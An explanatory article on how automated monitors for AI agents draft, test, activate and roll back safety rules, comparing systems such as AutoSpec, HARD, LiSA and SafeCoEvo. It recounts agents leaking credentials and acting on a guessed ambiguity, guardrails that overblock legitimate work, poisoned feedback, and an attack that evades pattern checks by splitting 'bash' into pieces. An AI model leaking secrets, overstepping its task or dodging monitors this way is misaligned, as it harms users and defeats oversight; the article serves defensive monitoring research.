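# Review, provenance and rollback of safety rules written by automated monitors

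## What is a machine-written safety rule, and why does it need checking?

A machine-written safety rule is a rule that software has drafted from examples, for allowing or refusing what an AI system does. The software is usually part of a monitor, a program that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can flag or block them. Since 2025, researchers and companies have built monitors that add to their own rules while in use. Most of these monitors supervise AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other programs with little human attention.

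Suppose a coding agent is investigating a bug in a company's repository. It opens a file that holds a cloud access key and posts the contents to an outside server. Someone reports the leak. The leak is now an incident, meaning a case that the monitor got wrong or that caused harm, and from which software may draft a rule. The drafting program looks for a feature that the leak has and most logged actions lack. It finds the network call and writes the rule "block network calls". Deriving a general rule from a particular case like this is called rule induction. The new rule goes live that evening in the monitor, which is a guardrail because it can refuse the agent's actions before they take effect.

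The next morning the agent tries to install a library. The installer has to contact a public package registry, the guardrail refuses, and the build fails. Every other project that needs a package fails the same way. Each refusal is a false alarm, a harmless case that the rule blocks. That afternoon a second key leaks anyway, because the script hands the job to another program and the log records no network call. This is a miss, a harmful case that the rules let through. An engineer reads the log, withdraws the rule and writes a narrower one that allows package managers but refuses any script that reads a credential and contacts an outside host.

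This hypothetical case adapts a worked example from *AUTOSPEC* by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), where the network rule is in place from the start. Its elements also appear in real systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the guardrail around the company's coding agent, mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. The guardrail blocks sending internal data outside, with an exception for installing packages that the project already declares. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes Codex, a coding agent whose internet access is off by default after setup, partly because secrets can leak. Customers can switch on a preset list of domains for common dependencies. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent allows dependency downloads by default. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the agent's proposed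 change shows the address and the command.

In these three products, people wrote the exception along with the block because they knew that programmers install packages. A program that drafts a rule from one leak has no examples of package installation to work from unless somebody supplies them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose reviewers go back over 40 recorded sessions. Ten leaked a credential and 30 did no harm. The rule "Block network calls" flags 21 of them, of which nine leaked a credential and 12 were harmless package installations.

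Precision is the share of flagged cases that really were harmful, here 9 out of 21, or 0.43. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the rule flagged, 9 out of 10, or 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts, F1 is twice the number of harmful cases caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 18 / (18 + 12 + 1), or 0.58. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a rule cannot score well by flagging everything. A rule that blocked all 40 sessions would have perfect recall, but a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of only 0.40. If the engineer's exception for package managers removes 11 of the 12 false alarms, precision and F1 both rise to 0.90.

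F1 becomes misleading when two rules make different kinds of errors. Suppose a log contains 20 leaked keys. One rule catches all 20 but also blocks five harmless installations. Another misses four keys but raises no false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.89. Yet five failed installations waste someone's afternoon, while four leaked keys may give strangers access to a customer database. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) identifies this equal treatment of all misclassifications as the measure's main drawback in security work. A false alarm may also be the more harmful error, for example if it blocks an urgent security patch.

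F1 also leaves out the harmless cases that the rule correctly allowed. The five false alarms above would be half of the harmless sessions in a log with ten of them, but only 0.1% in a log with 5,000, and F1 would be 0.89 for both. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about language models that grade other models, calls this omission a fatal flaw wherever both kinds of error matter.

Two separate rates are therefore more useful for a guardrail, because they show which kind of error needs work. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic reports both for its coding agent. In the log of 40 sessions, the rule "block network calls" has a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

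### Four forms of rule

A monitor may store a rule such as "block network calls" in a form quite different from this English phrase, and the form determines who can read the rule and how cleanly anyone can roll it back.

The tidiest kind of rule is a logical condition over logged events. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) turns each agent action into a record with fixed fields, including the actor, data, recipient and tool. A rule pairs a condition on those fields with a decision, such as refusing when the data is confidential and the recipient is external. Anyone who learns the vocabulary can read such a rule, and software can check whether two rules would give opposite decisions on the same event before either takes effect. Once a rule is deleted, later events always get the decisions that the remaining rules give. However, a language model often has to fill in the fields from free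 text, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that it can do so wrongly, so these guarantees apply only after that step. The rules also give no decision when no condition matches, so an accuracy figure for them means little without the share of events they covered.

A rule can also be a sentence that a language model reads each time it judges an action. One example in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies when an agent is about to run Python code, and blocks the action if the agent's plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders. Such rules can be long. Those in *AgentGuard* (2026), generalized from recorded failures of coding agents, include preconditions, exceptions and requirements for evidence.

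A sentence is the easiest form of rule for an outsider to read, but the reader and the model may interpret it differently. For example, they may differ on what counts as an "external" server. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, its name for the coding guardrail, asks organizations to define this for the model by listing their own repositories, storage and domains. Software also cannot test two sentences for a conflict in advance, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because the conflict appears only when a model applies them.

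OpenAI promotes gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of models that read a written policy each time they make a judgment, partly on how easily the policy can be revised. Removing a rule can be harder when software maintains the rule set. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) stores rules as sentences in a memory and periodically rebuilds the set from all the user reports received so far. If someone deletes a bad rule but keeps the reports it was based on, the rule may well return after the next rebuild.

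The third form is generated program code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in plain language. A language model writes a function that checks each proposed action, along with a formal statement of what the function must guarantee, and a separate program then tries to prove that the function meets that guarantee. In *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads records of failed tasks and writes small pieces of code that run at set points in an agent's work, including just before an action, which the code may veto or rewrite. A programmer can read all this, but a compliance officer probably can't. Restoring the previous version of the code is routine. Rules that rewrite actions deserve more suspicion than rules that veto them, because a user whose command was slightly altered may never learn that a rule intervened.

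The last form of rule is stored only in a model's numerical weights, with no written text. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a guardrail at the Chinese security company Sangfor, a small language model trained to label each conversation harmful or harmless. When a new threat appears, software generates about 4,000 training examples and retrains the model on them. If the model learned "block network calls" this way, the only trace would be a new tendency to refuse, spread across 1.7 billion weights, and nobody could find the rule itself. The model prints a justification with each verdict, but this explains only one case, and the model learned to write justifications from those of another model, so they are no substitute for a rule that people can inspect. The operator can undo a bad lesson by restoring the earlier weights, but this also discards everything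 else the model learned in the same round of retraining.

### The life of a rule

A rule of any form can pass through six stages: drafting, testing, sign-off, activation, observation and withdrawal. Hardly any system has all six as separate steps.

Drafting produces only a proposed rule. In testing, software replays old cases under that rule and looks for regressions, which are cases the guardrail used to decide correctly but would now get wrong. An operator can also run the rule on real traffic in shadow mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. Either test would have caught the problem with the rule "block network calls" within a day, provided the old cases or the live traffic included a package installation.

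Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) calls for something similar, in which developers or security analysts review the interactions the guardrail misjudged before anyone changes its lists of allowed and blocked behavior. This review is needed because an unfamiliar request may come from a new attack or from customers discovering a new feature.

Activation is the step at which the rule gains the power to block or allow actions, and it is separate from saving the rule. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) insist that permission to store something does not include permission to let it influence later decisions. They add that an update's success in one place is evidence that it is useful there, but does not authorize wider use. For example, a network ban that suits a machine full of payroll data should not automatically apply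 to the web team. Nguyen and colleagues build the distinction between saving and activation into their software. A rule that has passed its checks takes effect only when enough cases support it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it.

During observation, people and software watch what the active rule does, and its errors become new incidents. Withdrawal removes the rule. Rollback also includes returning to an earlier rule set and dealing with whatever the withdrawn rule caused, such as the builds that failed overnight. All of this depends on a provenance record, which stores where the rule came from, who or what checked it, and which version was in force at a given time.

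Auto mode in Claude Code, a product people use every day, has most of these stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the default on four of the company's plans. According to Anthropic's guide, the software reads a project's configuration files and the hosts and command names from recent sessions when the user requests it. It then drafts a description of the trusted environment and sometimes rules. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit single entries afterwards. One command has an AI model criticize custom rules for ambiguity or likely false positives. A panel lists recently denied actions, and a reset command deletes the user's customizations and restores the built-in rules.

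Other systems merge these stages. Xiao and colleagues' system drafts a rule after an incident and adds it to the active set with no manual step in between. Ming and colleagues report that people at Sangfor step in only to confirm that a threat is real and to take over when the software cannot resolve it.

### Why let software write the rules at all?

Organizations automate the writing of safety rules mainly for speed. Before Sangfor automated the work, its security team discovered each attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labeled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the model. Ming and colleagues say this took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat and that the team could handle three or four new threats a month, while new variants of attacks appeared daily. Rules also become outdated without any attacker because, as Ma and colleagues observe, the models, tools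 and prompts around them keep changing. Some rules also depend on local knowledge. What counts as a leak in a hospital may be ordinary correspondence in a sales office. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can write down all such boundaries before a system goes into service, so their monitor learns them from users' complaints.

Machine-written safety rules need checking because the system that judges conduct now also writes the standard it judges by. *AutoHarness* (2026), in which a language model writes the code that rejects an agent's unacceptable actions, states that the definition of what is acceptable is itself learned. Xiao and colleagues go further and have the agent that caused the incident describe the risky pattern and write the rule that will bind it. Even a good model with no bad intent can misread an incident, and the rule it drafts will then contain the same misreading. The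 rule also limits the evidence against it, because a blocked action never runs and nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. For example, a rule such as "block network calls" fills the log with refusals and leaves hardly any leaks, which would count as success on a measure based on leaks.

People can also write bad rules, and software can at least test its own drafts against thousands of old cases in minutes. The sensible response is probably to split the job, as Nguyen and colleagues do. A language model proposes rules, a conventional program checks them for form and contradictions, and a separate mechanism grants them power as evidence accumulates. The weak point is then the evidence, which comes largely from users. Kim and colleagues warn that users disagree with each other, blame the wrong cause, or report a mere preference as a safety problem. An attacker can also plant false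 examples, known as poisoned feedback, and a program that checks rules only for form and contradictions would pass the resulting rule.

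## How does a monitor turn incidents into rules?

To draft a useful rule, software has to find a condition that is true of the harmful cases but not the harmless ones. AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues' system, does this with formal logic, so people can follow every step. It starts with expert-written rules that a guardrail already enforces, and edits those rules as evidence of their mistakes comes in.

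### Traces, conditions and labels

Besides the existing rules, AutoSpec needs labeled traces and a vocabulary of conditions. A trace is a log of each action in one agent session, what the tool returned and the state of the agent's surroundings. A condition is a small program that checks one event in a trace and returns true or false. One condition for a coding agent is true when a command deletes files, and one for a household robot is true when the robot comes near a stove, a knife or a fire. Programmers write 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent beforehand, and AutoSpec cannot create new ones.

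A rule combines conditions, such as "the command deletes files, and the files are not temporary". The rule fires if a single event satisfies the whole combination. If any rule fires anywhere in a trace, AutoSpec classifies the whole trace as unsafe.

People also label whole traces. Someone who discovers a leaked key can usually tell which session leaked it but may not know which of the agent's actions caused the leak, and AutoSpec does not require them to find out. Ma and colleagues expect labels to accumulate in ordinary use, as users approve or reject the borderline actions an agent submits for confirmation.

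### From mistakes to conditions

AutoSpec replays every trace under the current rules and compares the results with the labels. A false alarm means that some rule is too broad, and a miss means that the rules are too narrow, so the type of mistake shows which way to change them. AutoSpec then proposes a repair, looks for cases where the new rules still fail, and uses those cases to propose the next repair. Computer scientists developed this cycle, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, for generating programs, where a checker can compare each attempt with a specification of what the program must do. A safety rule has no such specification, so passing the check here means only that the rules agree with the labels.

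The number of possible repairs is the main difficulty. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each of these could become an exception or a new rule. AutoSpec narrows the choice with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning whose output is a logical formula. Given background knowledge B and sets of positive and negative examples, it searches for a hypothesis H such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one.

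In AutoSpec, B lists which conditions are true at each event of each trace. The positive examples are the harmful traces that the rules missed, and the negative examples are the false alarms. H is a set of alternatives, such as "(p and q) or (r and s)", where all the conditions inside one pair of brackets must be true of the same event. An existing solver, ILASP, looks for the H with the fewest conditions.

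The solver receives only the current rules' mistakes, which keeps its task small, but its answer may also be true of many harmless traces that the rules handle correctly. AutoSpec therefore uses the answer only as a shortlist of promising conditions, builds several edits from it, and tests each edit on all the labeled traces.

### Edits, scores and stopping

AutoSpec can change a rule in four ways.

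| Edit | Effect on the logic | Example | Mistake it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | "A" becomes "A and B" | Block network calls only if the script also reads a credential | False alarms |
| Add an exception | "A" becomes "A and not B" | Block file deletion unless the files are temporary | False alarms |
| Add a branch | "A" becomes "A or B" | Also block a Python function that deletes whole directories | Misses |
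| Relax | "A and B" becomes "A" | Block network calls whether or not the script reads a credential | Misses |

A candidate can combine several edits, because an exception that removes false alarms may open a gap that only a new branch will close. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time, F1 on the code traces fell from 0.98 to 0.72. When they replaced the logic solver with a simple ranking of conditions by coverage, it fell to 0.20. These scores come from the traces AutoSpec learned from, so they measure how well each version searches, not how well its rules would work on new sessions.

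AutoSpec compares candidates by F1. It breaks ties by precision, then by the number of unresolved mistakes, then by the number of rules. Precision is a questionable tie-breaker for a safety rule because, when two candidates have the same F1, the one with higher precision has lower recall and so lets more harmful cases through.

If the best candidate scores higher than the current rules, it replaces them and a new round begins, so the score on the labeled traces can never fall. The process ends when no candidate scores higher, F1 reaches a target, or a fixed number of rounds is complete. Ma and colleagues state that no single edit could improve the final rules, but this can hold only for edits that AutoSpec tried. Their robot experiment ended because it ran out of rounds, just after F1 had risen from 0.885 to 0.933.

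### Repairing the network rule

In a worked example, Ma and colleagues apply the rule "block network calls" to 25 traces, 10 harmful and 15 harmless. In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms caused by package managers. It adds "is a package manager" as an exception, and precision rises to 0.75.

The rule missed one leak because the script used another program to do its job. That script read a credential and contacted an external host, so in the next round AutoSpec adds a branch that blocks any action that does both. The rule set still blocks network calls not made by a package manager.

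Ma and colleagues give only one score for the example, 0.75, but the other numbers follow from it. The rule caught nine leaks, and nine is 75% of 12, so three false alarms must have remained after the exception. The last row below assumes that the new branch adds no false alarms.

| Rule set | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block network calls | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
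| With the exception | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| With the exception and the branch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The repaired rules catch every leak but still block three of the 15 harmless sessions.

The new branch is also narrower than the method should produce. In Ma and colleagues' example, the solver compares the missed leak with two harmless package installations. The condition "reads a credential" is true of the leak and false of both installations, so it is enough to separate them. A solver that minimizes the number of conditions should return it alone, and the resulting rule would stop every script that reads a credential to log in. AutoSpec would reject that rule only if the labeled traces included enough harmless scripts that read credentials.

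The new branch also has a timing problem. AutoSpec requires both conditions to be true of the same event, but the script in the example reads the credential at one step and contacts the external host at another. Taken literally, the branch would not fire on the leak that prompted it. A programmer could fix this with a condition that checks earlier steps in the session, such as "this session has already read a credential". Ma and colleagues allow such conditions, and a guardrail against leaks can hardly work without them, because reading a key and calling a server are both routine on their own.

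### How accurate are the results?

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots. The 91 harmful code traces came from an existing benchmark of risky programs, and a language model generated the 100 harmless ones. Fifty-two of the robot traces were unsafe. Learning took about 20 seconds on a laptop for code and 12 seconds for robots, so computing time is no obstacle to revising the rules often.

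| Method | Code precision | Code recall | Code F1 | Robot precision | Robot recall | Robot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Language model shown ten labeled traces | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| AutoSpec, main result | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| AutoSpec, 70/30 split | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

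Ma and colleagues write that they measured the main result on traces AutoSpec had not seen, but this is inconsistent with their counts. The expert rules for robots missed 35 unsafe traces at a recall of 0.327, which implies 52 unsafe traces in the test. That is every unsafe trace in the robot data, so if the test traces were unseen, AutoSpec would have had no unsafe traces to learn from. Both main F1 scores also match the scores they report elsewhere for the traces used in learning.

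The code results are also inconsistent about the number of harmful traces. The expert rules missed one harmful trace at a recall of 0.974, which implies 38 in total. AutoSpec had two false alarms and no misses at a precision of 0.96, which implies 48. The two methods were evidently not tested on the same set of traces, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.98 is not a reliable measure of improvement.

A separate experiment gives better evidence. AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested the rules on the other 30%. F1 for code was 0.957, which is still very good. F1 for robots was 0.842, lower than the language model's 0.88, although those two scores come from different sets of traces.

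The robot scores most likely correspond to 16 unsafe sessions caught, two missed and four false alarms among 30 traces. If so, the learned rules blocked a third of the harmless sessions. The expert rules blocked no harmless sessions but missed two thirds of the unsafe ones. Whether the learned rules are an improvement depends on how much harm a missed session does in a given household, which F1 does not measure.

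Even the 70/30 split is an easy test. The harmful code traces cover 25 categories of risk with at most four traces each, so a random 70% includes examples of nearly every category, and the experiment measures how well the rules recognize new instances of known dangers. The harmless code traces came from prompts for operations that resemble the harmful ones without triggering the security conditions, which makes the two groups easier to separate with those conditions. The average code trace also has only 1.4 events, so most consist of a single action and cannot contain a two-step leak.

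### Language models as rule writers

AutoSpec can express only what its programmers foresaw. Other systems have a language model write the rules, which removes this limit but makes it harder to keep the rules few, narrow and consistent.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a system that learns from successful attacks on an agent. A language model reads the record of each attack and sends it to one of two writers, which are also language models. The policy writer handles failures of judgment, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, by editing the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The gate writer handles attacks with a recognizable command, such as a search for programs that run with administrator privileges. It writes text patterns that software compares with each command before the command runs. Doubtful cases go to the policy writer,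 because a careless pattern blocks harmless commands too.

The policy writer rewrites the whole policy every round, with instructions to merge related rules and keep the set small. The gate writer can only add patterns, and existing ones stay in force automatically.

Ruan and colleagues' own results show that this accumulation can achieve little. They tested a version with only the gate writer against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In five rounds, it went from no patterns to 97. Successful attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.2% (11 fewer) on the 82 tasks that had supplied the patterns, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% (two fewer) on 83 new tasks.

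HARD also learns only from attacks that succeeded, so the models that write its rules never see a harmless task that those rules blocked. How much this matters depends on the model. Ruan and colleagues measured how well an agent with a poisoned memory completed its user's legitimate tasks. The agent scored 57.8% without learned rules, 85.9% with rules written by GLM-5.2, and 7.2% with rules written by GPT-5.5. On tasks without an attack, the agent with GPT-5.5's rules still scored 94.9%, so testing only on clean tasks would not have revealed the damage.

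HARD reduced successful attacks, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. For poisoned memory, Ruan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 6.7% in their text and 13.9% in their results table, both far below the 63.9% for the unprotected agent.

### How many incidents justify a rule?

AutoSpec added its credential branch based on one missed leak, and HARD can also write a rule after a single attack. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the required evidence depend on what the rule will affect. After each task, a language model reads the trace and a verdict on whether the outcome was safe and the task complete. It may then edit five kinds of text: general safety instructions, short lessons, step-by-step procedures, lessons about permissions, and a guard policy, which the agent uses to interpret warnings from a separate guard model.

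The reviewing model can write a short lesson after a single failure. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to deal with power outages in the northern part of a city. The agent notices that the grid list does not show which sector is the northern one, but guesses and restores power to Sector 1. The reviewing model then writes a lesson against changing critical infrastructure while such an ambiguity remains. To add a new procedure, it needs to see the same failure in at least three separate tasks. It must leave the guard policy unchanged if the only evidence is a single false alarm or a single miss.

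This is a sensible precaution, since one change to the guard policy affects how the agent treats every later warning. But the thresholds exist only as instructions to the reviewing model. The software that validates an edit checks its format but doesn't count incidents or replay old tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, by contrast, software counts the supporting cases. In Cheng and colleagues' published prompt, the ban on reacting to a single error sits between comment markers, so some programs would strip it out. But a line outside the markers still reserves the guard policy for repeated failures.

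Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, the evolving texts reduced unsafe outcomes to 18.0%, from 28.4% with a fixed version of the same system. Task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%, so the system did not become safer just by refusing more. Periodically retraining the guard model lowered unsafe outcomes further, to 14.0%.

### A checklist that can shrink

An earlier design, *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), includes a way to delete rules. It is a guardrail that keeps a checklist for each type of action. Before an agent moves a file, for example, the guardrail may check whether a file with the same name already exists at the destination. One copy of a language model retrieves the checklist for similar actions and adds, merges or rewrites checks. Another copy runs the checks and deletes any it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate actions. If any remaining check fails, the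 guardrail refuses the action.

The deletions may help explain why AGrail raised few false alarms. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model, it allowed 95.6% of harmless actions on a benchmark of operating-system tasks. The same model without a checklist allowed 50%. But the benchmark has only 27 harmless scenarios, and on harmless web tasks AGrail allowed 86.7%.

The model classifies its own checks as mistaken or not, without any safe or unsafe labels, so a misconception shared by both copies can persist indefinitely. The order of incidents also affects accuracy. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the same cases and reran the system, accuracy averaged 72.8% with a spread of 8.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, and 99.1% with a spread of 1.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two companies using a weak model could therefore see the same incidents in a different order and end up with guardrails of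 quite different quality.

### Labels, vocabulary and the next case

All four systems depend on correct judgments about past cases. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, people labeled the traces by hand. In practice, Ma and colleagues hope to use users' approvals, which are less reliable because a hurried user may approve a dangerous action. Strict inductive logic programming must account for every example, so one wrong label among a handful of mistakes can change the learned rule. Testing rules on all the traces limits the damage, but a rule still scores better if it reproduces the wrong label. In HARD, another language model judges whether an attack succeeded. SafeCoEvo gets its verdicts from the benchmark, but a company running an agent has no equivalent source.

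The systems also need a vocabulary that can distinguish harm from ordinary work. If no combination of AutoSpec's conditions separates a harmful trace from a harmless one, its rules will still misjudge one of them. Ma and colleagues see some value in this, since programmers can use the remaining mistakes to find where a new condition would help. Even when a language model writes the rule, the rule's form may be too limited. After an attack involving a malicious software package, HARD's gate writer wrote a pattern that matched only when the name of a credential and a term for gaining extra privileges appeared on the same line. The package's code spread them over several lines, so the same attack succeeded again.

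Finally, rules learned from past cases work only if future cases resemble them. Cheng and colleagues froze their evolved system and compared it on new tasks with a fixed system that had learned nothing. On 200 tasks involving attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with the fixed system to zero with the evolved one. On 100 tasks about ordinary safety, they rose from 17% to 23%, and task success fell from 73% to 67%. The lessons may have transferred unevenly because about 60% of the tasks the evolved system had learned from involved attacks. Retraining the guard model further on the full sequence brought unsafe outcomes on the ordinary tasks back to 17%, the same rate as with the fixed system.

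Attackers can make the next case look different. In one of Ruan and colleagues' tests, the attacker had the agent store "ba" and "sh" under separate names, then join them to start the command shell bash. None of the 18 patterns in the combined version of HARD matched, and the agent ran the command. The version with only a policy writer had learned a general warning about disguised commands, and its agent refused.

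## Why do rules learned from a few incidents block too much?

The rule "block network calls" overgeneralizes, meaning it applies to cases beyond those that justified it. HARD's text patterns had the opposite fault and let attacks through because they were too narrow. Rules drafted from a few incidents tend to overgeneralize because there are few harmless cases to compare with the incidents, and because one broad rule may cover cases that need different decisions. Harmful actions are also so rare that most of the actions a rule blocks can be harmless even when its error rate is tiny.

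### Missing harmless neighbors

Suppose a monitor describes each action by 20 true-or-false conditions, much as AutoSpec does, and eight of them were true of a leak. Any rule that requires one or more of these eight conditions and no others fits the incident equally well, so there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible rules. The broadest require a single condition, such as a network call, and the narrowest requires all eight.

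Only harmless cases can show which of the 255 rules are too broad. A harmless action that shares one condition with the leak eliminates one rule, while an action that shares seven eliminates 127, because every rule built from those seven conditions would block it. The most useful harmless cases are therefore those that closely resemble the leak, such as a script that reads a credential and contacts the company's own server to log in. Even a long log of routine file edits helps very little, because the edits share few conditions with the leak.

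Incident reports seldom include harmless actions that resemble the harmful one, because nobody files a report when a build works. A language model that drafts rules can partly fill this gap with what it knows about software, but one-sided examples can also make a model more restrictive. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks after showing them a history of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused none of the tasks without that history and 14.8% of them after 20 refusals. The effect depends on the model, since Qwen3-30B-A3B never refused more than 1% of the tasks.

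Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, measured how much similar but harmless requests help a guardrail that learns from attacks. Each entry in Membrane's memory describes an attack strategy, when to block it, and when to allow a harmless request that resembles it. For example, an entry about weapons requests disguised as fiction or research also permits brainstorming about safety protocols. Membrane retrieves the entries most similar to each new request, and a language model discards those that do not apply and uses the rest to help decide whether to block the request.

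Choi and colleagues built the system one component at a time and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful chat requests, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Both also included harmless counterparts.

| Memory | Chat: harmless refused | Chat: harmful allowed | Agents: harmless refused | Agents: harmful allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 52.8% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| One-sided entries | 13.7% | 15.5% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
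| Entries learned from pairs | 3.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 22.3% |

One-sided entries, which contain only harmful cases, stopped most of the attacks, but false refusals tripled for chat and nearly doubled for agents. Pairing each harmful case with a harmless one removed the increase. For agents, though, the guardrail with pairs let through a few more harmful tasks than the one-sided version.

Even with pairs, a guardrail can become stricter as it learns. Choi and colleagues let the memory keep learning from live streams of an attack type it had never seen, and false refusals rose in 11 of the 12 streams. In the worst stream, false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while successful attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. Many operators would probably accept that tradeoff.

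Getting the pairs is the harder problem. HarmBench has no harmless counterparts, so Choi and colleagues wrote their own with a language model and had people validate the labels. The live streams also included the harmless half of each pair, whereas a company with a leaked key has only the harmful half.

### Cases that need different answers

Harmless examples cannot fix a rule whose wording covers both harmless and harmful actions. Suppose a rule applies to 10% of an agent's actions, and 30% of those should be refused. If the rule treats them all the same way, it will be wrong for at least 3% of the agent's actions, which is the error from allowing them all. Refusing them all raises the error to 7%.

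The unavoidable error is P × min(r, 1 − r), where P is the share of all actions that the rule covers and r is the share of those that the guardrail should refuse. The error is zero if all the covered actions need the same answer, and largest if half should be refused and half allowed. Kim and colleagues use this formula to explain why LiSA, their guardrail that learns from users' reports, writes narrower rules only where the reports conflict.

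At the end of each day, a language model reads the new reports of LiSA's mistakes and writes up to three broad rules. One rule from the experiments permits people in confidential roles to share general or public information. Software then merges rules that mean nearly the same thing.

The software also groups similar cases from all the reports so far. If a group contains at least one case that LiSA should have allowed and one that it should have refused, the software writes local rules that name the features that distinguish the two. In one group, somebody tells others that a friend attended a lecture. The correct answer was to allow this for public lectures and interfaith dialogue, and to refuse it for meetings of fringe groups with radical beliefs.

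For each new case, LiSA retrieves at most two local and two broad rules, and a language model decides which of them apply. If none do, LiSA relies on the original guardrail alone. Its examples of harmless cases that resemble harmful ones are mostly past false alarms, so LiSA can't learn where a refusal rule should end until it has blocked legitimate work and someone has complained.

### How much evidence is enough?

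A rule that was right in its only case has a raw accuracy of 1.0, the same as a rule that was right 20 times out of 20. LiSA therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy and, like VEPA, withholds a broad rule until enough cases support it.

Let θ be the chance that a rule gives the right answer in the next case to which it applies. Before any evidence, LiSA treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting cases and c contradictions, the posterior distribution of θ is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA scores the rule by a low quantile of this distribution. If it uses the 10% quantile, θ has a 10% probability of being below the score.

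If there are no contradictions, the probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1), so the 10% quantile is 0.1^(1/(s+1)).

| Supporting cases | Raw accuracy | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Kim and colleagues use the 5% quantile as a rule's score and require at least 0.55. With no contradictions, four supporting cases fall just short and five are enough. A rule needs about seven supporting cases if there is one contradiction, and about 15 if there are five.

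The weakness is that a rule's support includes the reports from which the model drafted it and every other report from that day with the same correct answer, whatever it was about. Suppose users report five actions that LiSA wrongly allowed, one involving a payroll file and four involving other matters. A rule drafted from the payroll case starts with five supporting cases and a score of 0.61, so it takes effect before being tested on any new case. If the software merges two similar rules from the same day, it adds their counts, so each report counts twice. Counting only cases that arrived after the rule was drafted would fix both problems, but rules would take effect later.

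Local rules have no evidence threshold. Kim and colleagues exempt them because a threshold would hide the conflicts these rules are meant to show. But two reports with opposite labels are enough to create local rules, and one of those reports may be false.

### Testing LiSA with wrong labels

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, in simulated streams of 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days. After each day, LiSA received the correct answer for every case it had misjudged. The scores are macro-F1 (the average of F1 for refusals and F1 for permissions), measured on separate cases. The original guardrail scored 0.818 before any learning.

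| Version | Macro-F1 | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.013 |
| Without the evidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.025 |
| Without local rules | 0.931 | 0.021 |
| Without either | 0.925 | 0.038 |

Most of the gain over broad rules alone comes from adding local rules. When all reports are correct, the threshold hardly changes the average, but it makes the result vary less by chance. The choice of model to write the broad rules matters even more than the local rules, since LiSA's score fell to 0.915 when the weakest of three models wrote the broad rules.

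In another test, Kim and colleagues reversed the label of each report with a fixed probability. They compared LiSA with two memory systems originally designed for agents that solve tasks: Synapse, which retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank, which turns past cases into general lessons. ReasoningBank normally learns from successes as well as failures, but here it received only the failure reports. This simplified version had broad rules but no local rules or evidence threshold.

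| Labels reversed | LiSA | ReasoningBank | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.863 |

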